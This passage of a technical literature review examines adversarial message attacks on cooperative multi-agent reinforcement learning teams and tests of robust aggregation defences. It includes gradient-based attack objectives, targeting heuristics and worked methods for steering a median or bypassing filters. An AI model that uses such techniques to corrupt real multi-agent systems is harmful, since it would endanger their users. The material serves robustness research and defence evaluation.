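| PredatorPrey, orthogonal | 3 | catch six randomly moving prey on a grid | 10 per catch, −0.5 per agent that tries and fails |
| PredatorPrey, diagonal | 3 | the same, with diagonal moves and no fixed grid positions | the same |
| TrafficJunction, small | up to 5 | cross one intersection by stopping or going | −10 per collision, with a small penalty for time |
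| TrafficJunction, large | up to 20 | cross four intersections by stopping or going | the same |

In each environment, the agents either shared their raw observations or used RIAL, in which they learn to choose messages from a small fixed set. The attacker used 20 steps of PGD to alter some of the messages one victim received, within the Euclidean distance limit of 1. The attack rate, which is the share of time steps with an attack, was about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

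Standen and colleagues compared the untargeted loss with two alternatives. Their maximum loss raises the probability of the action that the victim originally scored lowest. Their weighted loss spreads its effort over all the alternatives, in proportion to how bad the victim considers them. If $D(a)$ is the gap between the top score and the score of action $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability a softmax assigns to $a$, the attacker maximises

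$$L_w = \frac{\sum_a D(a)\log p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}.$$

Suppose three actions score 10, 9.9 and 0. The untargeted loss counts a switch to the second action as a success, even though the estimated drop is only 0.1. The maximum loss targets the third. The weighted loss puts 99% of its weight on the third and the rest on the second, which may be easier to reach.

The attacker also uses the gradient of the chosen loss to decide where and when to attack. For each message, it adds up the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the numbers in the message. For each agent, it selects the messages with the largest totals. It then picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest combined total, and alters those messages only if the combined total exceeds a threshold.

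This ranking would not work unchanged with a median, because most derivatives would be zero. An attacker could instead search each receiver's box for actions it can induce, and attack where one of those actions has a large clean margin.

With a median, the choice of sender also matters because taking over a sender removes its honest value. Suppose five senders would transmit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 in some coordinate. An attacker can put the median anywhere in $[3, 4]$ by taking over the sender of 1, anywhere in $[2, 3]$ by taking over the sender of 9, and anywhere in $[2, 4]$ by taking over the sender of 3. Different senders may supply the median in different coordinates, but there are few combinations to compare, only 36 when the attacker captures two of nine senders.

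### Changed actions and collisions

The clearest results come from the large traffic junction with shared observations. At an attack rate of 0.25, they were:

| Attack | Attacked actions changed | Collisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Baseline timed by the ratio of highest to lowest score | 100% | 0.17 | −29.1 |
| Baseline timed by the gap between highest and lowest score | 96% | 8.08 | −110.5 |
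| Maximum loss | 99% | 11.94 | −152.2 |
| Weighted loss | 99% | 13.55 | −169.8 |

The ratio-timed baseline changed every action it attacked but caused almost no collisions. In the small junction, at an attack rate of 0.75, it again changed every attacked action, and collisions stayed at 0.01, the same as without an attack. The attack using the maximum loss changed only 63% of the actions it attacked but raised collisions to 1.64.

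Standen and colleagues also changed the loss function but kept the ranked message selection. In the large junction at the 0.25 rate, the reward was −31.1 with the untargeted loss and −169.8 with the weighted loss. With randomly selected messages, the rewards were −31.1 and −164.2, so message selection contributed little here.

The obvious explanation, that the weighted loss picks a worse action, cannot be right for this environment. A car can only stop or go, so there is only one alternative to promote, and both losses push towards it. They differ in the size of their gradients. Let $g$ be the victim's action margin and $p$ the probability of its preferred action. Differentiating the two losses gives

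$$|\nabla L_u| = (1-p)\,|\nabla g|, \qquad |\nabla L_w| = p\,|\nabla g|,$$

where $L_u$ is the untargeted loss. A collision costs 10, so when the wrong action would cause one, the margin may be about 10 and $1-p$ about 0.00005. The untargeted loss then has a tiny gradient, and the attacker ranks this moment near the bottom. It prefers moments when the victim hardly cares whether it stops or goes. Under the weighted loss, the dangerous moment ranks near the top.

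The weighted loss therefore probably did more damage mainly by improving the timing and the choice of victim. The gap-timed baseline supports this explanation. It used the untargeted loss and random messages, but attacked when the victim's scores were furthest apart. At an attack rate of 0.75, it reduced the reward to −261.1, the lowest in any test, compared with −190.4 for the weighted loss.

Environments with more actions gave mixed results. In diagonal PredatorPrey at the 0.25 rate, the weighted loss reduced the reward from 35.6 to 24.0, while the untargeted loss reduced it only to 32.8. In orthogonal PredatorPrey, the untargeted loss did slightly more damage, reducing the reward from 42.4 to 38.7, while the weighted loss reduced it to 39.6. Across all environments, communication methods and attack rates, the complete gradient-ranked attacks did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios.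 In those scenarios, Standen and colleagues report an average improvement of 42% over the baselines.

None of these systems pooled messages with a median or trimmed mean. The experiments show how much the attacker's objective and timing matter, but not how well such pooling would protect a team.

### Weak effects on a learned protocol

The attacks did far less damage to teams that used RIAL. In the large junction, the reward was −25.8 without an attack and between −25.0 and −27.1 under the weighted loss, depending on the attack rate. The strongest attack there reduced it to −32.8 and raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67. In diagonal PredatorPrey, the maximum loss lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7 at the highest attack rate. The predators still caught as many prey but took longer.

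Part of this robustness may come from the limit on the attack, which could move a message by at most 1. The messages were pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two different messages were at least 2 apart and the attack could not turn one into another. The threat model examined here has no such limit, so a malicious sender could transmit any of the four messages. The tests do not show how much harm that would do.

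The strongest attack on the large junction changed almost none of the actions it attacked (the share rounded to zero) at the rate where it did the most harm. RIAL agents choose both a message and a movement at each step, and Standen and colleagues appear to count only changed movements. The altered messages the victim received may have changed what it told its teammates, who then made the mistakes. If so, an attack can reduce the team's reward without changing the victim's movement at that step.

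### Attacks that helped the team

Some attacks raised the reward. In the navigation task with shared observations, the team earned 1.56 without an attack and up to 2.04 under attack at the 0.25 rate. The average number of agents at the goal rose from 2.7 to up to 2.89 out of three. With RIAL, the reward rose from 0.68 to up to 1.38. At the 0.75 rate, most attacks on this task were harmful again.

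If the agents had learned the best possible policy, no changed action could have increased their expected reward. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were stuck in local optima, policies that small adjustments could not improve, and that their own assumption that the agents were well trained was wrong. This weakens any attack that relies on the victim's scores, because an action the victim scores low may be a good one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the scores by altering observations so that teammates' views of the world disagree, but disagreement, like a low score, is only a proxy for lost reward. An attacker who learns from the reward itself can find out which changes help the team and stop making them.

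## Which attacks have the published defences been tested against?

Few published defences for messages between agents have been tested against an attacker who optimises through the defence. The only defence designed around a median has been tested against nothing stronger than random values.

### A flocking controller with a median

Bhowmick, Shabbir and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Attack-Resilient Multi-Agent Flocking Control Using Graph Neural Networks*, simulated 100 agents that had to match velocities without colliding. Each agent could communicate only with its neighbours, the agents within 2 metres, and broadcast three vectors summarising how its velocity and position compared with theirs. Each agent took the coordinate-wise median of its neighbours' vectors from the previous step, and a second median over its neighbours' neighbours from the step before that. A neural network computed the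 agent's acceleration from these medians and the agent's own vectors.

Bhowmick and colleagues trained this network by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. They recorded 240 runs of a central controller that sees every agent, and the network learned to reproduce the controller's accelerations. The attacks described so far still apply because they need only a frozen policy. But there is no team reward, so the damage has to be judged by whether the flock holds together.

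In the test, five of the 100 agents broadcast numbers drawn at random from [−0.3, 0.3]. The attacker needed to know only the length of a message. The swarm still formed a flock with the median but dispersed with a plain average. Without an attack, the two controllers performed about equally well.

This is weak evidence about optimised messages, partly because few agents received malicious messages at first. If the starting positions are spread evenly over a disc with the stated radius of 10 metres, an agent starts with about four neighbours, and fewer than one agent in five has an attacked neighbour.

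Random errors also tend to cancel. The agents control their acceleration, so an error that always points the same way builds up in the velocity. Over the 300 steps of the plotted run, a constant error changes the velocity about 17 times as much as independent random errors of the same typical size. An attacker who knew the network could work out which end of each median's interval pushes the agent the wrong way, and keep the median there.

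### Does a robust median make a robust controller?

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that if honest agents outnumber attacked ones among every agent's direct neighbours, the agents' pooled vectors stay bounded, however large the malicious values are. This condition matches the usual breakdown point of a median.

The proof has a gap at the second median. It assumes that if most of each neighbour's neighbours are honest, then most of the neighbours' neighbours taken together are honest too. This can fail because the neighbours may share the same honest contacts but have different attacked ones. Suppose five honest agents receive messages from one another and from two honest scouts. Each scout receives messages from those five agents and from four attacked agents that send messages to nobody else. Every agent then has an honest majority among its direct neighbours, but the second median for any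 of the five covers eight attacked agents and only seven honest ones. The result holds if honest agents also outnumber attacked ones among the neighbours' neighbours, a condition that the proof states before trying to simplify it.

Bhowmick and colleagues also call it "easy to verify" that robustness in the aggregation layer "determines the robustness of the overall controller". If robustness means a bounded output, the network does not need the median, because its hidden units use the tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1. The acceleration therefore stays bounded even if the aggregate does not. The output is also bounded when a plain average feeds the same kind of network, yet the swarm that used an average broke apart.

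If robustness means staying close to the right acceleration, a bounded aggregate does not guarantee it, as the three-coordinate example showed for discrete actions. A wrong acceleration also moves the agent, changing the honest messages at later steps and which agents receive them. The theorem bounds the pooled vectors but not these later effects. Bhowmick and colleagues leave tests against other attacks, including some specific to flocking, for future work.

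### A median under a learned attack

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. It proposes a different defence, a message filter, and uses a median as a benchmark. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24 × 24 grid as quickly as possible. One of the six was selfish and learned by reinforcement learning to cover as many cells as it could by itself. It could mislead the others through its messages.

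The receivers normally add up their neighbours' messages. Mitchell and colleagues replaced the sum with a median without retraining the receivers, then trained a selfish agent with the median in place. They also trained selfish agents against the plain sum and against their own filter, which gives each message a weight. The share of the free area that the whole team had covered after 58 steps was:

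| Pooling rule | No attacker | Attacker trained against the sum | Attacker trained against this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 71.9% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Weighted sum (the filter) | 70.4% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Median | 50.9% | not tested | 55.9% |

With the median, a selfish attacker did little harm through its messages. The honest agents covered an average of 8.5% of the area each without an attacker and 8.4% with one. With the sum, their average fell from 12.0% to 5.8%. The team using the median covered more ground in total when one member was selfish, because that agent explored greedily.

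But the median also removed most of the benefit of communicating. A team with no communication covered 45.9%, only 5 points less than the team with the median. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the median filters out most honest messages along with the malicious ones. A simpler explanation may be that the median shrinks the pooled vector. Their formula divides each message by roughly the number of neighbours before adding them up. If the median acts on these divided terms, then with all six agents in range the pooled vector is about a sixth of the size the receivers were trained on. Receivers that barely respond to messages are hard to mislead, so the result does not show how a team trained with a median would perform.

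The attacker was also weaker than the one examined here. Its objective was to cover ground itself rather than to harm the team, and its training penalised messages that differed greatly from the honest ones. It learned a general way of altering messages instead of searching the reachable box for a harmful aggregate at each step.

A literature search up to December 2026 found no other direct test of median message pooling under a learned or optimised attack, and no such test of a trimmed mean. It found no study that uses the receiver's weights to optimise messages through either rule on a communicative reinforcement learning benchmark. Standen and colleagues optimise messages with white-box gradients, but against teams without a robust aggregator.

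Some multi-agent reinforcement learning methods use trimmed means to pool learned parameters during training. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes how this work moved from a central coordinator that computes the trimmed mean to agents that each trim the values from their own neighbours. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces trimming with a cross-check, in which agents relay what they received so that others can compare copies that arrived by different paths. Neither method protects the messages of a team whose policies are already frozen.

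### Weighting messages by plausibility

Other defences judge each message separately and reduce the influence of suspicious ones. A false message that passes the check can have as much influence as an honest one, so these defences are not robust aggregators in the sense used here. Their tests show how much the result depends on whether the attacker takes the defence into account.

The filter of Mitchell and colleagues relies on the fact that agents near each other should see related things. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here predicts how closely two agents' messages should agree given their relative positions. For each neighbour, the receiver compares three hypotheses:

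- The neighbour is telling the truth.
- It is describing a realistic scene unrelated to its surroundings.
- It is describing something that could not occur.

The probability of the first hypothesis becomes the weight of that neighbour's message.

Mitchell and colleagues tested four attackers. The faulty attacker has no goal. The naive attacker optimises its messages without knowing about the filter. The cautious attacker suspects there is a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. The omniscient attacker knows the filter and optimises its messages through it.

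In the first experiment, each of six agents saw a 9 × 9 patch of a photograph and had to decide whether the whole picture showed an airplane or a car. Without a filter, the naive attacker reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 50.2%, no better than guessing. With the filter, accuracy was 76.2% without an attacker, 75.2% against the naive attacker, 73.5% against the cautious one and 63.5% against the omniscient one.

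Mitchell and colleagues had optimised the cautious attacker against a simpler filter, which checks each message on its own. Against that filter, the attacker reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 54.0%, but the same messages were almost harmless against the other defence.

The omniscient attacker gets little guidance on how to improve if it starts training with messages that the filter gives almost no weight, because those messages have almost no effect. The same problem arises with a median when a malicious value starts far outside the range of honest values. Mitchell and colleagues solved it by first penalising distance from the honest message, which kept the attacker's messages where the filter still gave them weight, and then removing the penalty. The attacker saw only the message it would honestly have sent, not those of its teammates, so even this attack was weaker than one that knows all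 the messages of the current step.

The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, much as a trimmed mean needs a trimming level. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 74.8% when the receivers allowed for two attackers and 57.8% when they allowed for one.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a filter with little effect on honest teams cannot catch every attack, because a capable attacker can imitate honest messages as closely as necessary. They therefore judge a filter by the most damage an attack can do while getting past it. By that standard, the grid experiment is less favourable than it first appears, because with the filter on, the selfish agent trained through it covered 31.0% of the area, compared with 13.6% for the one trained without it.

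### Rebuilding suspicious messages

Xue and colleagues described this filter as a defence against random attacks and called its performance under designed attacks unclear, although the omniscient attacker is a designed attack. In their own defence, a detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second network rebuilds the messages the detector flags. The agents then pool the repaired messages as usual, which in CommNet means taking a plain mean.

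The first attack used one malicious agent, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the team's reward. In a predator-prey game with three predators using CommNet, it reduced the reward by 40% without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% with one. There was no obvious loss at the start of the attacker's training, when it was still sending random noise, so a test using only noise would have made a defence look unnecessary.

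Xue and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the filter against it, using labels that showed which messages were malicious. The reward returned almost to its normal level. The filter also worked on TarMAC, a system in which agents learn how much attention to pay to each message. In the smaller traffic junction, TarMAC's success rate was 99.9% without an attack, 87.2% with one, and 96.4% with both the attack and the filter.

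Xue and colleagues next froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The reward in the two predator-prey games fell again, by about 30% and 20%, so most of the original damage returned. They conclude that a single filter is "brittle" and that an attacker who adapts to it can easily exploit it. The retrained attacker had no access to the filter's weights, so a white-box attacker might reduce the reward further.

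Their remedy, called ℜ-MACRL, treats attack and defence as a game. It alternately trains a new attacker and a new filter, each against the best mixture of opponents found so far, and keeps all of them. The final defence picks at random from the trained filters. Its average reward in the game was higher than a single filter's in every setting they report. In the two predator-prey versions, it scored 41.75 compared with 40.74, and 35.38 compared with 31.91. These gains are modest. They are also averages within the game, and training a fresh attacker against the finished mixture would be a harder test.

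Repairing messages can also do harm. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that ℜ-MACRL reduced the win rate to 80.9% in one test because it altered correct messages. The paper's own defence instead trains the team to spread its communication more evenly across channels, so that the team depends less on any one channel.

### Reliability weights

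ADMAC, a defence by Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, leaves messages as they are and limits how they enter the decision. Each message adds a number to the score of every action. A separate network, the reliability estimator, compares the message with what the receiver has seen and remembers, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. If $v_0$ is the receiver's own vector of action scores, $f(o, m_j)$ the contribution of message $m_j$ and $w_j$ its weight, the final scores are

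$$v = v_0 + \sum_j w_j\, f(o, m_j).$$

Yu and colleagues tested this with five agents in each of three tasks. In one, agents searched for food and told each other what they had found. In another, they converged on a fixed prey, and in the third they had to help each other collect treasure. The attacker altered each message with a set probability, using one of four methods:

- It added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, to messages whose numbers lie between −1 and 1.
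- It drew ten random messages and sent the most harmful.
- It took a single gradient step of size 1 in every coordinate.
- It took five gradient steps of size 0.3.

The last three methods aimed to make the receivers' best action less likely. Yu and colleagues plot the number of steps each team needed to finish, and ADMAC had the best overall results. It beat defences including Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble, which follows the consensus across random subsets of the messages. The ensemble resisted attacks to some extent, but teams using it were slow to finish even without an attack because, like a median, it discards information that only one agent has.

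Yu and colleagues do not say whether the gradients in these tests passed through the reliability estimator. If the gradients bypassed it, the tests could make the defence look much stronger than it is. Suppose one message would lower the action margin by 3 at full weight but gets a weight of 0.1, while a milder one would lower it by 1 but gets a weight of 0.9. The first then lowers the margin by 0.3 and the second by 0.9. An attacker who leaves out the estimator sends the first message and lowers the margin by only a third as much as the second would.

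The gradient attacks used to train the estimator could not have taken it into account, because it did not exist yet. The test attacks used different step sizes and numbers of steps but had the same goal. Five steps is also a short search. Yu and colleagues expect the estimator to struggle, even without an attack that targets it, when messages carry information that the receiver cannot check, which is when communication is most useful.

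### Newer defences and a retest of CroMAC

CroMAC (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats the incoming messages as several views of the same situation and trains the policy to keep its decision when they change slightly. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) retested CroMAC for comparison with its own defence, Herm, and also tested a version of the Ablated Message Ensemble. The paper's attacks used gradients to push each receiver's action probabilities away from their clean values.

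The success rates below are for a StarCraft battle and the smaller version of Hallway, a task in which agents must reach a goal at the same time. The attacks changed each number in a message by up to 0.3 times the typical largest value.

| Task | Defence | No attack | One gradient step | Five gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | CroMAC | 64.5% | 0.3% | 31.4% |
| StarCraft | Message ensemble | 77.8% | 34.2% | 65.2% |
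| StarCraft | Herm | 79.0% | 35.5% | 63.5% |
| Hallway | CroMAC | 99.3% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| Hallway | Message ensemble | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hallway | Herm | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |

CroMAC's performance nearly collapsed under the one-step attack. The ensemble failed in Hallway even without an attack, which Song and colleagues attribute to every message there being essential. The attack, as their formulas define it, also appears to alter every message, not just a minority, which would leave the ensemble without a majority of unaltered messages to rely on.

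The five-step attack never did more damage than the one-step attack at the same scale, in any of the four tasks or with any of the three defences, although it should be the stronger of the two. Under the checks described earlier, this points to a problem with the attack. One likely cause is its extra limit on the Euclidean distance it could move a message. Changing each number in a 128-number message by 0.3 moves the message a distance of about 3.4. If the limit was 1 in the same units, as the formula suggests, the five-step attack could not move a message nearly as far. The last column is therefore weak evidence of how well these defences would withstand a thorough search.

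Song and colleagues say that gradients flow freely through Herm to the original messages, so the attack on Herm took account of how it pools them. The pooling rule also has a weakness that these attacks may not have exploited. Herm gives more weight to observations that differ from the receiver's own, in order to gather new information. Suppose a receiver pools its own message with those of four teammates. Three have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its own, and a malicious one has a similarity of −1. Under Herm's formula, the malicious message gets 55% of the weight, whereas a median gives such an outlier no extra influence.

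*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a module called Herald to a trained team without changing its policies. Herald predicts what each teammate should be sending from earlier messages and the others received in the same step. If a message looks untrustworthy, Herald replaces it with the prediction.

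Herald was tested in a StarCraft battle with six agents in which 90% of honest messages were lost. The attacker either changed random fields of a message, replayed an old message, or used gradients to choose the changes that would most alter the receiver's action. The gradient attack was the most damaging. It significantly reduced the win rate, which was 52.5% without an attack, even when it altered only 10 of a message's 33 fields and reached each receiver only 10% of the time. Switching on Herald's verifier restored much of the lost performance.

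These conditions were harsher than a median could tolerate. An honest message arrived only 10% of the time, so when the attacker injected false ones 50% of the time, a receiver got about five false messages for every honest one. The test was lenient in another respect, because Hu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each type of attack and so tested each one on the kind of manipulation it was trained to recognise. They call the gradient attack an idealised white-box attack because the attacker must know which messages the receiver got and the internal state of the receiver's tracker. But the gradient targets the receiver's action, and they do not describe an attacker who also tries to get past the verifier.

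### The defences compared

| Defence | Pooling rule | Attack tested | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking controller, Bhowmick and colleagues | Coordinate-wise median | Random values | Message length only |
| Substituted median, Mitchell and colleagues | Median in place of a sum | Selfish agent trained by reinforcement learning | Learned with the median in place |
| Gaussian-process filter, Mitchell and colleagues | Sum weighted by probability of truth | Faulty, naive, cautious and omniscient agents | From none to full knowledge of the filter; the omniscient agent optimised through it |
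| Message filter, Xue and colleagues | Rebuilds flagged messages, then pools as before | Learned attack, retrained against the frozen filter | No weights; adapted to the filter by trial and error |
| ℜ-MACRL, Xue and colleagues | Random choice among several such filters | Collection of learned attacks | No weights; adapted to mixtures of filters during training |
| ADMAC, Yu and colleagues | Sum of action scores weighted by reliability | Noise, best of ten random messages, one and five gradient steps | Policy weights for the gradient attacks; use of the estimator not stated |
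| Ablated Message Ensemble, Sun and colleagues | Consensus across random subsets of messages | The same four attacks, in the tests by Yu and colleagues | Policy weights for the gradient attacks; use of the ensemble not stated |
| CroMAC, retested by Song and colleagues | Learned combination of several views | Noise, one and five gradient steps | Policy weights for the gradient attacks |
| Herm, Song and colleagues | Sums weighted by similarity and dissimilarity | Noise, one and five gradient steps | Policy weights; gradients pass through the pooling |
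| Herald, Hu and colleagues | Replaces rejected messages with predictions, then pools by attention | Random changes, replayed messages, gradient-chosen changes | For the gradient attack, the policy, received messages and tracker state; use of the verifier not stated |

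## What happened when attacks were adapted to robust aggregation elsewhere?

No published test has optimised messages through a median or trimmed mean in a reinforcement learning team. The nearest evidence comes from graph neural networks, which pool vectors from many sources when making a prediction, and from federated learning, which pools them while training a model.

### Graph networks with an exact median

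A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, partly from their connections. In each layer, a node pools its neighbours' vectors with its own, much as an agent pools messages. The attacker usually adds or removes edges to change whose vectors a node receives, and cannot write the vectors directly.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, replaced the usual weighted mean with a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean. They first tested the unmodified model by trying every possible change of one edge at each node. For 80% of the nodes in one citation network and 85% in another, adding a single well-chosen edge changed the node's predicted class.

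They then attacked every version with Nettack, an existing method, which could change one to five edges per target. Nettack chooses edges using a simplified network that has no median, so this was a fixed attack. The robustness score averages accuracy over the five budgets, with more weight on the larger ones. For attacks on a target's own edges in the Cora-ML citation network, the score was 20% with the weighted mean, 37% with the trimmed mean and 38% with the median. Without an attack, all three versions classified about 86% of nodes correctly.

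The median and trimmed mean scored almost the same because they were nearly the same rule. The trimmed mean dropped 45% of the values at each end, rounded down, which with ten or fewer inputs leaves only the one or two middle values that the median uses. Nodes in this network have fewer than six neighbours on average, and many have only two or three, so four or five added edges can outnumber the honest vectors. Part of the damage therefore falls outside the median's robustness guarantee, which requires an honest majority.

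Chen and colleagues did not repeat their exhaustive search on the networks that use a median. The search needs no gradients, so it would still have worked with a median and would have found the exact worst case for one edge. A brief literature search found no later adaptive test of these exact rules.

### Transferred and adaptive attacks

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 published defences and selected seven popular ones before running any experiments. Each defence faced two attacks. The transferred attack applied edge changes computed on an ordinary network to the defended one. The adaptive attack used full knowledge of the defence, and the researchers kept adjusting it until it worked well. Robustness scores were 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network facing its own strongest attack.

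The 40% drop is in a score based on accuracy, not in accuracy itself. For attacks on single nodes, the score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole graph, the researchers first subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the graph, so the same loss of accuracy becomes a larger percentage drop. If that classifier gets 65% right and an attack lowers a network's accuracy from 80% to 75%, the network's advantage over the classifier falls by a third, but its accuracy falls by only a sixteenth.

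The average also covers two kinds of attack. In half of the settings, the attacker altered the graph before training, and in the rest it attacked a network whose weights were already fixed. Only the second kind resembles an attack on a frozen policy.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the defence. One defence, SVD-GCN, replaces the graph with a simplified approximation that filters out many of the edges an ordinary attack adds. Gradients through this step are unstable, so the researchers replaced the step, only for the attack, with a formula for how much of each added edge would survive. This took about three days to develop, and the resulting attack reduced accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

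These results support the prediction that testing a team's robust aggregator with messages optimised against a policy without one will overestimate its robustness. They don't justify predicting a 40% overestimate, because only one of the seven defences, the Soft Median, pools vectors with a robust aggregator.

### The Soft Median

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues designed the Soft Median as a smooth relative of the coordinate-wise median. If $\bar m$ is the coordinate-wise median of the received vectors $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and $d$ is their length, the Soft Median is

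$$s = \sum_j w_j m_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert/(T\sqrt d)}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert m_k - \bar m\rVert/(T\sqrt d)}}.$$

Like the smooth median described earlier, it approaches the plain mean at a high temperature $T$, but at a low $T$ it returns the received vector closest to the median. Graph networks also multiply each weight by the strength of the connection.

Each vector gets one weight for all its coordinates, so an attacker can no longer choose each coordinate of the aggregate independently. But it can still place its vector exactly on the median. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the attacker sent (−3, −1, 1), which became the median and lowered the action margin from 1 to −1.3. With a Soft Median at $T = 0.5$, the same message would get 90% of the weight and lower the margin to −1.1. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, but they show that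 the Soft Median can fail in the same way as the exact median.

A soft rule is also more exposed to moderate outliers than to extreme ones. In 2020, Geisler and colleagues measured this for a similar rule, the Soft Medoid, by placing outliers 1,000 or 10 units from the centre of the honest points. At high temperatures, the Soft Medoid moved less than its hard counterpart when the outliers were far, but it could move more when they were close and numerous.

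The 2021 experiments allow a direct comparison of transferred and adaptive attacks. The networks with a Soft Median also used diffusion, a preprocessing step that connects each node to up to 64 others that a short random walk is likely to reach. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML when the attacker could change one edge for every ten in the graph:

| Pooling | No attack | Attack computed on an ordinary network | Attack computed on this network |
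|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82.7% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Weighted sum with diffusion | 84.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 82.4% | 75.2% | 69.0% |

The Soft Median network was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one under the transferred attack and 5.5 points more accurate under the adaptive attack. The transferred attack therefore made the defence look about twice as effective.

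Diffusion accounts for some of that advantage. When the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contained, accuracy was 14.1% for the ordinary network, 40.0% with diffusion alone and 52.3% with both diffusion and the Soft Median. Geisler and colleagues expect that the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without diffusion. One likely reason is that diffusion gives each node more vectors to pool, which keeps a few added edges in the minority, whereas a small team of agents has no similar source of extra senders.

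The choice of optimiser also mattered. A greedy attack, which rarely reverses an edge change, reduced the Soft Median network's accuracy to 74.9%, while an attack that could revise its choices reduced it to 69.0%. Against the ordinary network, the greedy attack was slightly stronger. A tester who compared optimisers only on an undefended model could therefore pick the wrong one for a model with a robust aggregator.

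*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes another attack that further lowered the Soft Median's estimated robustness. The attacker needs gradients for nodes that are not yet neighbours to decide which edges to add, but the Soft Median's formula leaves those nodes out. The researchers therefore measured the distance from the median to every node in the graph during the attack. They also switched off the limit of 64 connections and started from edge changes that had worked on an ordinary network. They restored the complete defence before measuring its accuracy. The Soft Median kept some advantage over an undefended network in some settings, though less than originally reported.

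A malicious teammate is already in the pool, so it would not need the first of these changes. The choice of starting point is more relevant, because an attack through an exact median can also stall if it starts in the wrong place.

Other results favour the Soft Median. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in a graph of 2.4 million products, computing the edge changes directly on the defended network. When they could change as many edges as the target had, they changed the prediction for 95% of targets if the network used a weighted sum, but only 25% if it used the Soft Median. On a graph of 111 million papers, the figures were 98% and 30%. A rule related to the median can therefore withstand some white-box attacks that defeat an average. A stronger optimiser might still have changed more predictions, and on a smaller graph a later attack did far more damage.

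### Larger attack budgets

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran adaptive attacks on single nodes in Cora ML and varied how many edges the attacker could change. They compared the Soft Median with an ordinary network, with a classifier that ignores the graph, and with their own design, RUNG. The budget is a percentage of the target's number of connections:

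| Budget | Ordinary network | Soft Median | RUNG | Graph ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 40.7% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 62.7% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| 150% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| 200% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 69.3% | 72.6% |

The figures are averages over five random data splits. Results vary considerably between splits, by about 11 points for the Soft Median at a budget of 100%.

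The number of pooled vectors helps to explain where the Soft Median collapses. A target with $d$ neighbours pools $d+1$ honest vectors, including its own. If the attacker deletes $k$ edges and adds $a$, the target pools $d+1-k$ honest vectors and $a$ malicious ones. The malicious vectors are a minority as long as $a + k < d + 1$, so the attacker cannot gain a majority with a budget of 100% or less. It usually can with a budget of 150%. This count leaves out the strengths of the connections and any changes the attacker makes further away in the graph.

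By this count, the rows up to 100% resemble a team with an honest majority. At the 100% budget, the Soft Median helped a great deal, with 46.7% accuracy compared with 2.7% for the ordinary network, but more than half of the targets were still misclassified despite the honest majority.

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated bias. The Soft Median approximates a rule that minimises the sum of absolute distances, in which every added vector pulls the result by a constant amount, however far away it is. One pull does little, but pulls in the same direction add up. The exact median behaves similarly, because each additional malicious value can move it further along the ranking of the honest values.

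RUNG reduces this bias by ignoring neighbours that differ too much. Leaving aside a correction for the number of connections, a neighbour at distance $y$ gets the weight

$$w = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a cutoff. If $\gamma = 2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a weight of 1.5, one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.5, and one at distance 2 or more has no influence. The network also keeps returning to the node's own features. Under the largest attack it was almost as accurate as the classifier that ignores the graph, which suggests that it can largely fall back on what it knows without its neighbours.

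This is the clearest evidence that better pooling can survive an adaptive attack, but it may not work as well for messages. In RUNG, a neighbour's pull (its weight times its distance $y$) is $1 - y/\gamma$, so the closest neighbours pull hardest. Hou and colleagues observed that the attacks on RUNG concentrated on edges between similar nodes. An edge attacker has to find existing nodes that are both similar and harmful, whereas a malicious sender can write a vector with both properties. Like a median, RUNG's cutoff could also discard a real warning that only one agent sends.

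### From changed edges to changed messages

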